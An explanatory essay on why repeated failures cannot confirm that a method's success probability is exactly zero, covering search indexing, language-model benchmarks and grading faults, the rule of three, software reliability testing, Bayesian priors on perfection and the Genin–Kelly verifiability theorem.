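# Can testing show that a method will never succeed on some cases?

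## Methods, cases and zero chance of success

A method with no chance of success on a case and a method with a very small chance can both fail every time they are tested. Repeated failure therefore does not show that a search engine will never find a certain document, or that a program will never solve a certain problem, though people often draw that conclusion. Statisticians and software testers have long faced this difficulty. It has become pressing for people who evaluate language models (programs that produce text piece by piece), because they can run a model thousands of times on one question without a success and still not know whether its chance of success is zero.

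### A search tool that never finds the file

Legal departments use a Microsoft tool called eDiscovery to search a company's mailboxes and stored documents. The tool looks words up in a prebuilt index, but some files are not indexed properly. Microsoft lists reasons such as an unsupported file type, a file that is too large, or a password. The tool still indexes such a file's properties, including its title and author, so a search for a keyword in the title finds the file. A search for a keyword that occurs only in the body does not return the file as an ordinary hit, although the user can ask for a separate list of "partially indexed" items.

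Suppose a records officer tests the tool on password-protected files whose passwords she has. She picks a word at random from the text of one file, searches for it and looks for the file among the ordinary hits. She does this fifty times and never finds the file.

A *method* is a procedure for handling cases, with its version, settings and budget fixed. The officer's method is the search tool with its present index, plus her rule for picking words. A *case* is one problem, document, input or question to which someone applies the method, so each file in her test is a case. A *trial* is one run of the method on one case, and the *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether the trial succeeded. The officer grades by looking at a list of hits. The *success probability*, s, is the chance that a single trial on a given case succeeds. If all n trials on a case fail, the result is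 a *zero-success record*.

The officer could calculate s for these files. Suppose one file is titled "Lease", and the word "lease" accounts for 10 of the 4,000 words in its text. Then s is 10/4,000, or 0.0025, and fifty trials will all fail about 88% of the time. Another file is titled "Scan 41", and nothing in its indexed properties occurs in its text, so s is zero and every trial will fail. Only the second file is an *unreachable case*, one for which s is exactly zero under the stated method. A *failure region* is a set of cases that are all unreachable, such as every password-protected file in the company whose indexed properties share no word with its text.

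A list of troublesome cases does not by itself identify the cases where a method will always fail. In an example from Microsoft, an organisation has 1,629,904 fully indexed items and 10,025 partially indexed ones (0.62% by number and 7% by size). Searches will still find some of the 10,025 because of a word in the subject line. The list also has gaps. Microsoft notes that the system does not mark emails with image attachments as partially indexed, so text in those images can be missing from the index without warning.

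Researchers in information retrieval have studied the same problem on a larger scale. *Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (2024) distinguishes documents that a system never indexed from documents that are in the collection but that the system makes hard to reach. The usual measure of the second problem is "retrievability". According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), researchers estimate it by sending a system many simulated queries and recording how easily each document surfaces. A document missing from the index has an s of zero, while one that the system nearly always ranks too low may have a small positive s. Both can produce the same count of failed queries.

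### "It has always failed", "its chance is tiny" and "its chance is zero"

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested the small language model Qwen3.5-9B on a set of command-line tasks, with 32 trials on each. The model solved mlflow-register once and never solved token-auth-websocket. Suvarna and colleagues present repeated trials as a way to separate tasks that a model cannot solve from tasks that it solves unreliably. Elsewhere they write more carefully of tasks outside a model's reach "at budget n". That qualification matters because, if the chance of success on each trial were 1/32 for both tasks, 32 trials would produce no success about 36% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time. One success rather than none is therefore very weak evidence that the two tasks differ in kind.

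People often confuse three claims when they discuss such results. The first, "it has failed every time so far", describes only past trials. Anyone can check it by counting, but it implies nothing about the next trial without a further assumption.

"Its chance is below ε" is a claim about the method itself, not only its record. Here ε is a small positive threshold that somebody has to choose, and a case with s at or below it is *practically unreachable at ε*. A run of n failures can support this claim because it puts an upper limit on s at a stated level of confidence. How small ε should be depends on how the method is used. A chance of one in a thousand is negligible for a lawyer who runs two searches, but not for a service that handles a million queries a day.

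"Its chance is zero" means that the case is unreachable, and it involves no threshold. Support for this claim has to come from knowledge of how the method works, such as a proof.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate notation for these claims. It defines one set of questions by observation (at least one success in n samples) and another by probability (s above ε), and it treats the question of which outputs have exactly zero probability separately from both. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes obtainable answers from likely ones. If the input is allowed to determine a model's word choices, the model may be able to produce an answer that it would hardly ever produce by sampling. Two states of a model can therefore have the same obtainable outputs but give them very different probabilities. Someone who reports that training gave a model a new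 ability may mean that s rose from zero, or only that it rose from below ε to above it.

### What "permanent" can mean

A claim of permanent failure also needs a scope. The narrowest claim covers only the method as it stands. The officer's search for words in the body of "Scan 41" will keep failing as long as nobody changes the index, the settings or the file.

A wider claim covers the same method with more attempts or other settings, which have different effects. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − s)³². This is about 64% when s is 1/32 and zero when s is zero. Extra attempts can therefore produce a success on a case that is only practically unreachable, but not on one that is truly unreachable.

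New settings can help with either. Microsoft says that eDiscovery's advanced indexing option runs optical character recognition (software that reads text in images). This may make a scanned contract in a document library searchable, but it may not work for the same scan attached to an email, because advanced indexing skips emails that the system never marked as having a problem.

Language models offer a similar example in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. Ten disks need at least 1,023 moves. If a model must list every move in one reply and its limit on reply length is too short for the list, s is zero however capable the model is. Some commentators blamed such limits when reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) failed on large versions of the puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion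 of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with ten trials for each number of disks. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Reply length could therefore account for some of the earlier failures, but probably not all of them.

The widest claim is that no successor to today's method will ever succeed. Trials of today's method provide very little evidence for this, and even a proof may not cover every successor. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that search systems that represent each document by a single fixed-length list of numbers can never return certain combinations of documents as their top results. The result does not necessarily hold for systems that use several lists per document, so an engineer could avoid the limit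 by building a different kind of system. A claim about all successors is safest when the case has no solution, such as making 24 by arithmetic on the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 3.

The word "unreachable" carries the narrowest of these meanings unless another is stated: s is zero for the method as it stands.

### Deterministic and randomised methods

A deterministic method gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so s is either 0 or 1. One trial shows which, if the grader is right. Searching an unchanged index for one fixed word is deterministic. The officer's test had values of s between 0 and 1 only because she picked her words at random.

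Language models usually run as randomised methods. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one of them. Wu and colleagues point out that the usual formula gives every token a positive probability, so every finite output that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability. If any permitted output would satisfy the grader, s is above zero, though it may be extremely small. However, many users set the software to discard unlikely tokens before drawing, which can reduce s to exactly zero. This setting is therefore part of the method, and two people who run the same model with different settings are testing different methods.

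Users can also switch the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. In principle this makes the method deterministic, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

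The explanation is rounding. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which token scores highest. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Responses can also differ significantly when the number or version of the graphics processors running the model changes, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

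When someone uses such a model over the internet, other customers' traffic adds randomness that the user cannot see. A single failure at temperature zero does not prove that s is zero unless the tester also controls the batch size and the machine.

### Why a trial fails

A trial can fail for at least four reasons. The method may be unable to handle the case, so that its chance of success, s, is zero. It may be able to handle the case but have been unlucky. The case may have no correct answer, or the grader may have rejected a correct one. Only the first reason is a limit of the method, and counting failures does not distinguish it from the others.

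Cases without a correct answer have caused confusion. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The study scored the models on versions with more than five pairs and a boat that held three, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues pointed out have no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the rules allow very few solutions.

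The Apple researchers replied in *The Illusion of Thinking* that they had narrowed their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and that performance mostly collapsed from three pairs onward, where a solution takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because three pairs can cross, so those failures need another explanation. The failures on six or more pairs show nothing about the models' ability to solve the puzzle. The 100-pair result isn't evidence that the original models could solve it either, because it comes from a different model and a larger boat.

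Whether an impossible case counts as unreachable depends on what the grader accepts. For every method, s is zero if only a working solution counts, but it can be high if "there is no solution" counts as correct. *TSLM* (2026) describes a language model that searches through a tree of possible steps. In a test on 100 sets of numbers that cannot make 24, the model ended without offering a solution on 97, while the comparison methods generally made up invalid solutions.

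Faults in grading can be just as hard to see from the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of programming problems. The company took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the automatic test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, are also broken. Some of these have tests that check so little that incomplete work passes.

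A bad test does not always reduce s to zero, because a model may have information about what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests checked for a parameter that the description did not explicitly require, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

Smaller mismatches of format can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues gave their models prime factorisation problems and used a grader that required plain numbers joined by multiplication signs. Some models wrote repeated factors as powers or restated the question before answering, so the researchers had to convert these answers to stop the grader from failing them for their format.

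Another method's success on the same case can rule out some of the possible explanations for failure. Qwen3.5-9B failed token-auth-websocket 32 times, but a larger model, GLM-5.2, succeeded in 26 of 32 trials under the same automatic grader. The task therefore has a solution, and the grader accepts at least one form of it, although it might still reject a correct solution written differently. If it did not wrongly reject any of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, that model was either unable to solve the task or unlucky. Its forecast before starting, an 88% chance of success, does not help distinguish between the two.

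## Repeated failure on one case

Qwen3.5-9B's 32 failures on token-auth-websocket are consistent with a small s, its chance of success on each trial, but they rule out a large one. If s were one half, the chance of 32 failures in a row would be about one in four billion.

### The bound after n failures

If the trials on a case are independent and each succeeds with probability s, all n of them fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A tester picks a permitted error rate α, usually 5%, and finds the value u at which this probability equals α:

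(1 − u)ⁿ = α, which gives u = 1 − α^(1/n).

The value u is an *upper confidence bound*, a limit computed from the data that falls below the true value at most a stated share of the time. A tester who reports u after n failures is wrong only if s is above u, and in that case a run of n failures has a probability below α. For 32 failures and an α of 5%, u is 8.9%.

The 95% confidence level (1 − α) is how often the procedure gives a true limit, not the probability that s is below 8.9% on this particular task. Stating that probability requires some view of how plausible the different values of s were before testing.

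Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln α. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is conservative, because 3/n is always slightly larger than the exact bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% bound on s | Rule of three | Exact 99% bound on s |
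|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| 132 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.037% | 0.056% |

A hundred more failures on token-auth-websocket would thus lower the 95% bound from 8.9% to 2.2%. Wu and colleagues sampled some questions 8,192 times and give an exact bound of 0.03656% for a question that a model failed every time.

The test does not reject any value of s from 0 to u. Zero is always included, because a method with no chance of success is certain to fail all n times, so no number of failures can count against it. The bound u never reaches zero, since α^(1/n) is below 1 for every finite n. Lowering it to a threshold ε takes about 3/ε failures, or 3,000 for one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. The records officer's fifty failed searches give a bound of 5.8%. The file titled "Lease", with an s of 0.25%, and the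 unreachable "Scan 41" are both well below it.

Doctors use the same rule for harmful events that have never happened to their patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The 1983 article discusses a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients who received a new agent had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the result is very weak evidence that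 the new agent is safer.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when a journal reports a complication rate of zero and when they have not yet had a complication themselves.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound depends on three assumptions: the trials are independent, s stays the same throughout, and the grader is correct.

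Repeated trials can easily lose their independence without the tester noticing. Suppose a server stores its first answer to a question and returns the stored copy to every later request. A tester who sends the question 1,000 times has run only one trial, and the bound after one failure is 95% rather than 0.3%. If results come in groups of ten that always agree, 1,000 failures count as 100 and the bound is 3%. Language models at temperature zero can come close to repeating a single answer. In the Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 answers to one prompt shared their first 102 tokens. If an opening like that determines the model's approach, a thousand trials test only one approach. Methods that keep notes between attempts cause a different problem, because a later attempt may build on an earlier one or repeat its failed approach.

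If s changes between trials but the trials stay independent, the bound still holds for the average of s over the n trials. This is because, for a given average, n failures in a row are most likely when every trial has the same s. However, that average may not be the relevant figure. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 trials the limit on reply length was too short for any correct answer. Those trials were certain to fail, so they provide no evidence about the method with a longer limit. The other 500 give a bound of 0.6%, twice the bound calculated from all 1,000. The bound also does not apply to future trials if the provider has since replaced the model.

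The bound is weaker if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. If it rejects half of them at random, the chance that a trial passes is s/2. Thirty-two failures then limit s/2 to 8.9%, and therefore s to 17.9%. In general, the tester has to divide the bound by the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.

That share can differ from one method to another. If a faulty programming test rejects the function name that one model always uses, that model could fail the test any number of times and still have an s of 1. Wu and colleagues had to correct format mismatches mostly in their base model's answers, because the version trained on the same kind of task generally followed the expected format. Without the corrections, only the base model would have had many extra failures.

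A person can check the grader by reading some of the rejected answers. If she reads 100 of 8,192 rejected answers, chosen at random, and finds none correct, she can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the rejected answers are correct. The much smaller figure of 0.037% still relies on the grader. A grader that accepts wrong answers does not undermine a record of zero successes, because that fault could only have added false successes.

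### Software that has never failed

Engineers of safety-critical software do the same arithmetic for a program that has never failed in testing. They count failures and want to show that the failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why it makes sense to speak of a failure rate. A program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, but inputs come unpredictably from its surroundings, so errors occur as if at random.

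How low the rate has to be depends on the use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement exempted software faults, which they thought unreasonable where engineers quantify every other risk. The limit is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

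If failures arrive at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−rt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/r, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. If r is 10⁻⁹, the test needs 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli made a similar point by calculating the average wait for a first failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, the wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

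Butler and Finelli also examined several ways round the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. Extending this trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, engineers had tested the system for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times.

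Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two go wrong together. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's failure rate is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, and engineers could feasibly test each version's failure rate. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

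Even a long test with no joint failures can miss this kind of dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so if the failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably still produce no joint failures.

Systems that receive few inputs need less test time, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten inputs a second or more, so this does not help with the aircraft requirement.

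In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the problem after two decades. By then, fast, cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They pointed out that when testers can run so many trials, doubts about the test equipment matter more, including doubts about the check that decides whether each output is right. A billion clean runs are weak evidence if that check misses one kind of failure. They also said they had not set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can practically collect.

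In their 1993 article, they calculate that for an observer who begins in a particular kind of ignorance, a program that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running as long again. Such an observer therefore needs a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours. An engineer who needs a median of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the program meets that requirement.

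### Allowing for a chance of exactly zero

Bayesian statistics can assign a probability to the claim that s is zero, which a confidence bound does not do. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of s is before the trials, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic example. It assumes a uniform prior, under which every value of the success probability s from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n straight failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2), which is about 1% when n is 100. The rule never gives zero because a uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuous range and so assigns none to the single value s = 0. Data cannot raise a prior probability of zero, so the posterior probability that s = 0 stays zero however many failures follow.

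The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the principle that only logical impossibilities should be given probability zero and only logical certainties probability one. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Because unreachable cases exist, an analyst who follows the rule must give s = 0 a positive probability.

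Call the size of the lump w. The remaining 1 − w covers the positive values of s. Let L be the chance of n failures averaged over those positive values, with each weighted by its prior probability. If s is zero, n failures are certain. Bayes' theorem then gives

probability that s = 0 after n failures = w / (w + (1 − w) × L).

Suppose that w is 1/2 and that the rest of the prior is uniform. The average of (1 − s)ⁿ over s from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), so L is 1/101 after 100 failures. The posterior probability that s is zero is then 1/(1 + 1/101), which is 101/102, or 99.0%.

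If w is still 1/2, the rest can instead follow a Beta(0.01, 1) distribution, under which the probability that s is below x is x^0.01. Its average is about 1%, but half of its weight lies on values below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A hundred failures are unsurprising for nearly all values of s under this distribution. After n failures, L is Γ(1.01) × Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1.01), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For 100 failures L is 0.950, so the posterior probability that s is zero is 1/1.950, or 51.3%, up only slightly from 50%.

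| Prior probability that s = 0 | Spread of the rest | After 32 failures | After 100 failures | After 8,192 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Uniform | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1/2 | Beta(0.01, 1) | 51.0% | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 1/100 | Uniform | 25.0% | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| 0 | Uniform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Beta prior, reaching 99% would take about 10¹⁹⁹ failures. The posterior eventually approaches certainty for any prior that puts positive probability on zero, but for any feasible number of failures, the analyst's choice of prior determines the answer.

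More trials offer little help in choosing between the two spreads, because analysts who use them disagree sharply about whether s is zero but agree on almost everything a tester is likely to observe. After 100 failures, an analyst with w = 1/2 and a uniform spread gives the next trial about one chance in 10,400 of success, while an analyst with the Beta spread gives it about one in 20,700. Even over the next million trials, they put the chance of at least one success at about 1% and 4%, respectively.

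Neither spread is obviously unreasonable. The uniform one makes s as likely to be between 0.9 and 1 as between 0 and 0.1, which few people would believe of a hard problem. The Beta spread puts a lot of weight on extremely small values of s, but language models do produce such values. For example, if only one wording of an answer is acceptable, and it takes 100 tokens that each have probability one half, then s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

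Winkler and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the prior in the medical examples, using priors without a lump at zero. For the 167 patients, several priors that statisticians regard as expressing ignorance gave upper 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues preferred to use what doctors already knew, so they built a prior around the old agent's risk of 0.15%, which gave an upper limit of 0.11% after 167 patients.

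They had a personal reason to care about the difference between zero and nearly zero. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. If the programme's false-positive rate had been exactly zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. With the rule-of-three upper bound as the rate, the probability was only about 2%, because the disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior after consulting medical experts and arrived at about 5%. The upper bound gave the least alarming diagnosis of the three, although it looks like the cautious figure to use.

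### Where such a prior could come from

Software researchers call a lump at zero the *probability of perfection*. It is the probability that a program has no faults that could ever make it fail, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini have all worked on the idea. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good engineering practice mostly bears on this probability. Efforts to avoid bugs, remove them or prove that none remain are evidence that a program might be perfect, but not direct evidence that it fails, say, once in 10,000 hours rather than once in 1,000.

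The distinction matters for systems with long lives. A program that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is almost certain to fail within 100,000 hours, while a program with a 90% probability of perfection has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Likewise, when a method keeps failing on a case, the lump caps the chance that it will ever succeed, however many more attempts it gets. After 100 failures, the cap is about 1% for the analyst with the uniform spread and 49% for the one with the Beta spread.

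Littlewood and Rushby applied the idea to a complex main system with a simple backup. If the main system fails on one demand in a thousand and the backup has a 99% probability of perfection, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000 per demand, because this can happen only when the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs is risky because both may fail on the same hard inputs, but whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the input. A single mistake, such as a misread specification, could still distort the estimates for both systems.

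All of this needs a defensible probability of perfection, and such numbers are scarce. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. If ten out of ten past products met their target and the analyst starts from a uniform prior, the rule of succession gives the next product an 11/12 chance, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the most useful data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how to check judgements about perfection. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents are often wrong. An analyst who takes a prior from such an analysis should allow for this.

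With a language model, another possible source is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested such estimates on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with access to the research literature and software for calculation. Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five whose wording was faulty. For two of those five, the model had found an answer that was correct for the conjecture as written but did not settle the question the mathematicians had meant to ask.

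The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 conjectures averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it produced nine. By a standard measure of accuracy, a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have done better. The nine solutions look sound, because Khaitan and colleagues had each one checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. However, some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts.

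The forecasts were somewhat informative. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. An analyst could therefore reasonably use such forecasts to decide which cases deserve a larger lump of prior probability at zero. Using the stated probabilities themselves as a prior would be a mistake, at least for this model on this kind of problem, because they would greatly understate the chance that a case is unreachable.

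The study cannot settle how large the lump should be. The model kept only conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance, so Khaitan and colleagues have no data on its judgement when it considers a problem hopeless. The 78 unsolved conjectures can't be counted as unreachable either, because if each three-week effort is a single trial, one failure gives an upper bound of 95% on s. A more direct test would ask a model for forecasts on cases it had not selected, including some where it gave itself almost no chance, and then run thousands of trials on those. This could show whether a forecast of 1% is about right. It could never prove a forecast of exactly zero, though a single success would disprove one.

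## Why exact zero can be refuted but not confirmed

No number of trials can confirm, at a fixed error rate, that s is zero. The proof needs little more than the chance of n failures in a row.

### A proof from continuity

Suppose a tester decides to run n trials on a case and chooses a rule for when to declare "s is zero". The rule can use the results in any way, but whenever s is positive, the chance of wrongly declaring zero must be at most 5%.

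We write this chance as D(s). To calculate it, she lists every record (a sequence of successes and failures) after which she would declare zero. A record with j successes has probability sʲ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and D(s) is the sum of these probabilities over her list. The sum is a polynomial in s, so it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in s changes D(s) by as little as one likes.

As s shrinks towards zero, D(s) approaches D(0) while staying at or below 5%, so D(0) cannot be above 5% either. D(0) is her chance of declaring zero when s really is zero. Limiting her wrong declarations of zero to 5% therefore means that she also has at most a 5% chance of declaring zero when it is true, whatever n is.

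When s is zero, she always sees n failures. If she declares zero after n failures, D(0) is 100%, but her error rate is far above 5% for very small positive values of s. If she doesn't, D(0) is 0%. She can raise D(0) to 5% by adding chance to her rule, for example by rolling a twenty-sided die after n failures and declaring zero only if it lands on 20. But she would get the same D(0) by rolling the die without running any trials.

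More trials reduce the error for any particular positive s, but however many trials are run, the error is still close to 100% for some smaller s. The table gives the chance that a tester will declare zero if her rule is to do so after n straight failures.

| True value of s | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (declaring zero is correct) | 100% | 100% |
| One in a thousand | 37% | Almost 0% |
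| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The tester cannot avoid this problem by leaving n open and stopping when she feels ready. Suppose she would declare the success rate zero after 40,000 straight failures. If the trials are independent and the true rate is s, that record has probability (1 − s)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is close to 100% for small enough s. The problem remains if the trials are dependent, because the chance of at least one success in n trials is still at most n × s, so n failures become almost certain as s approaches zero.

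### One success refutes zero

If s is zero, the method never succeeds. A single correctly graded success therefore proves, without any statistical uncertainty, that s is positive. Qwen3.5-9B's one success on mlflow-register in 32 trials showed that the task was reachable for that model, if the grader was right. No number of failures on token-auth-websocket could prove that task unreachable.

The proof depends on the grader, because a wrongly accepted answer can produce a false refutation. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, 1,000 trials on an unreachable case will produce at least one apparent success about 63% of the time. Checking a refutation requires examining only one answer, whereas checking a long record of failures requires sampling from thousands.

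Refuting zero may also take a very long time. With a success rate s, the first success takes 1/s trials on average. If s is one in a million, 1,000 trials have only about a 0.1% chance of refuting zero. No test of fixed length has a good chance of refuting zero for every positive s.

### The theorem of Genin and Kelly

The fact that a single value of s can be refuted but not confirmed is a special case of a general result. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) identified exactly which hypotheses random samples can confirm. They call a hypothesis *verifiable* if, for every error rate α above zero, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two requirements. When the hypothesis is false, the chance of declaring it true must be at most α at every sample size. When it is true, the chance of declaring it true must approach 100% as the sample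 grows. A hypothesis is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable.

Their theorem states that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is *open* in the *weak topology*. A topology describes mathematically which possibilities lie near one another. In the weak topology, two probability distributions are near each other if they give nearly the same probabilities to the events a tester can observe. A trial here has only two outcomes, so s determines the whole distribution, and two distributions are near each other when their values of s are close.

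A hypothesis about s picks out a set of values. The set is *open* if, for every value in it, all possible values close enough to that value are also in it. A set is *closed* if the values outside it form an open set. "s is positive" is open because all values close enough to a positive value are also positive. If s is 0.001, for example, everything between 0.0005 and 0.0015 is positive too. "s is zero" is the negation of "s is positive", so it is closed. It is not open, because there are positive values as close to zero as one likes. By the theorem, it is therefore refutable but not verifiable.

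Trials can verify "s is below 0.001" because it is open. "s is at most 0.001" is not open, because 0.001 satisfies it but values just above 0.001 do not. The difference matters little in practice, because verifying that s is below 0.001 also shows that the case is practically unreachable at that threshold. The only practically unreachable cases that trials cannot confirm this way are those where s is exactly 0.001.

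The theorem assumes that trials are independent and all have the same distribution. It also requires a suitable measure of distance between outcomes and a countable list of basic observations that is enough to distinguish them. For each observation on the list, the tester must be able to tell whether it occurred, except perhaps with probability zero. These conditions are trivially met when the only outcomes are success and failure.

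Genin and Kelly prove the negative half of the theorem with a more general version of the continuity argument. If a hypothesis is not open, it is true in some possibility but false in others arbitrarily close to it. A test that is likely to declare the hypothesis true in the first possibility is almost as likely to declare it true in some nearby possibilities where it is false. Allowing a higher error rate does not help, because the theorem also shows that a hypothesis verifiable at any one α is verifiable at every α. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) adds the requirement that a larger sample should never reduce the chance of a correct rejection by more than α. Some textbook tests violate this requirement, but the same hypotheses are falsifiable with or without it.

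Genin and Kelly use the example of a coin. Trials can refute the hypothesis that its chance of heads is exactly one half but can never verify it, because the chance might be 0.5001 or 0.500001. A zero chance of success is easier to refute, since one genuine success rules it out with no risk of error. Rejecting fairness always carries some risk, because a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails.

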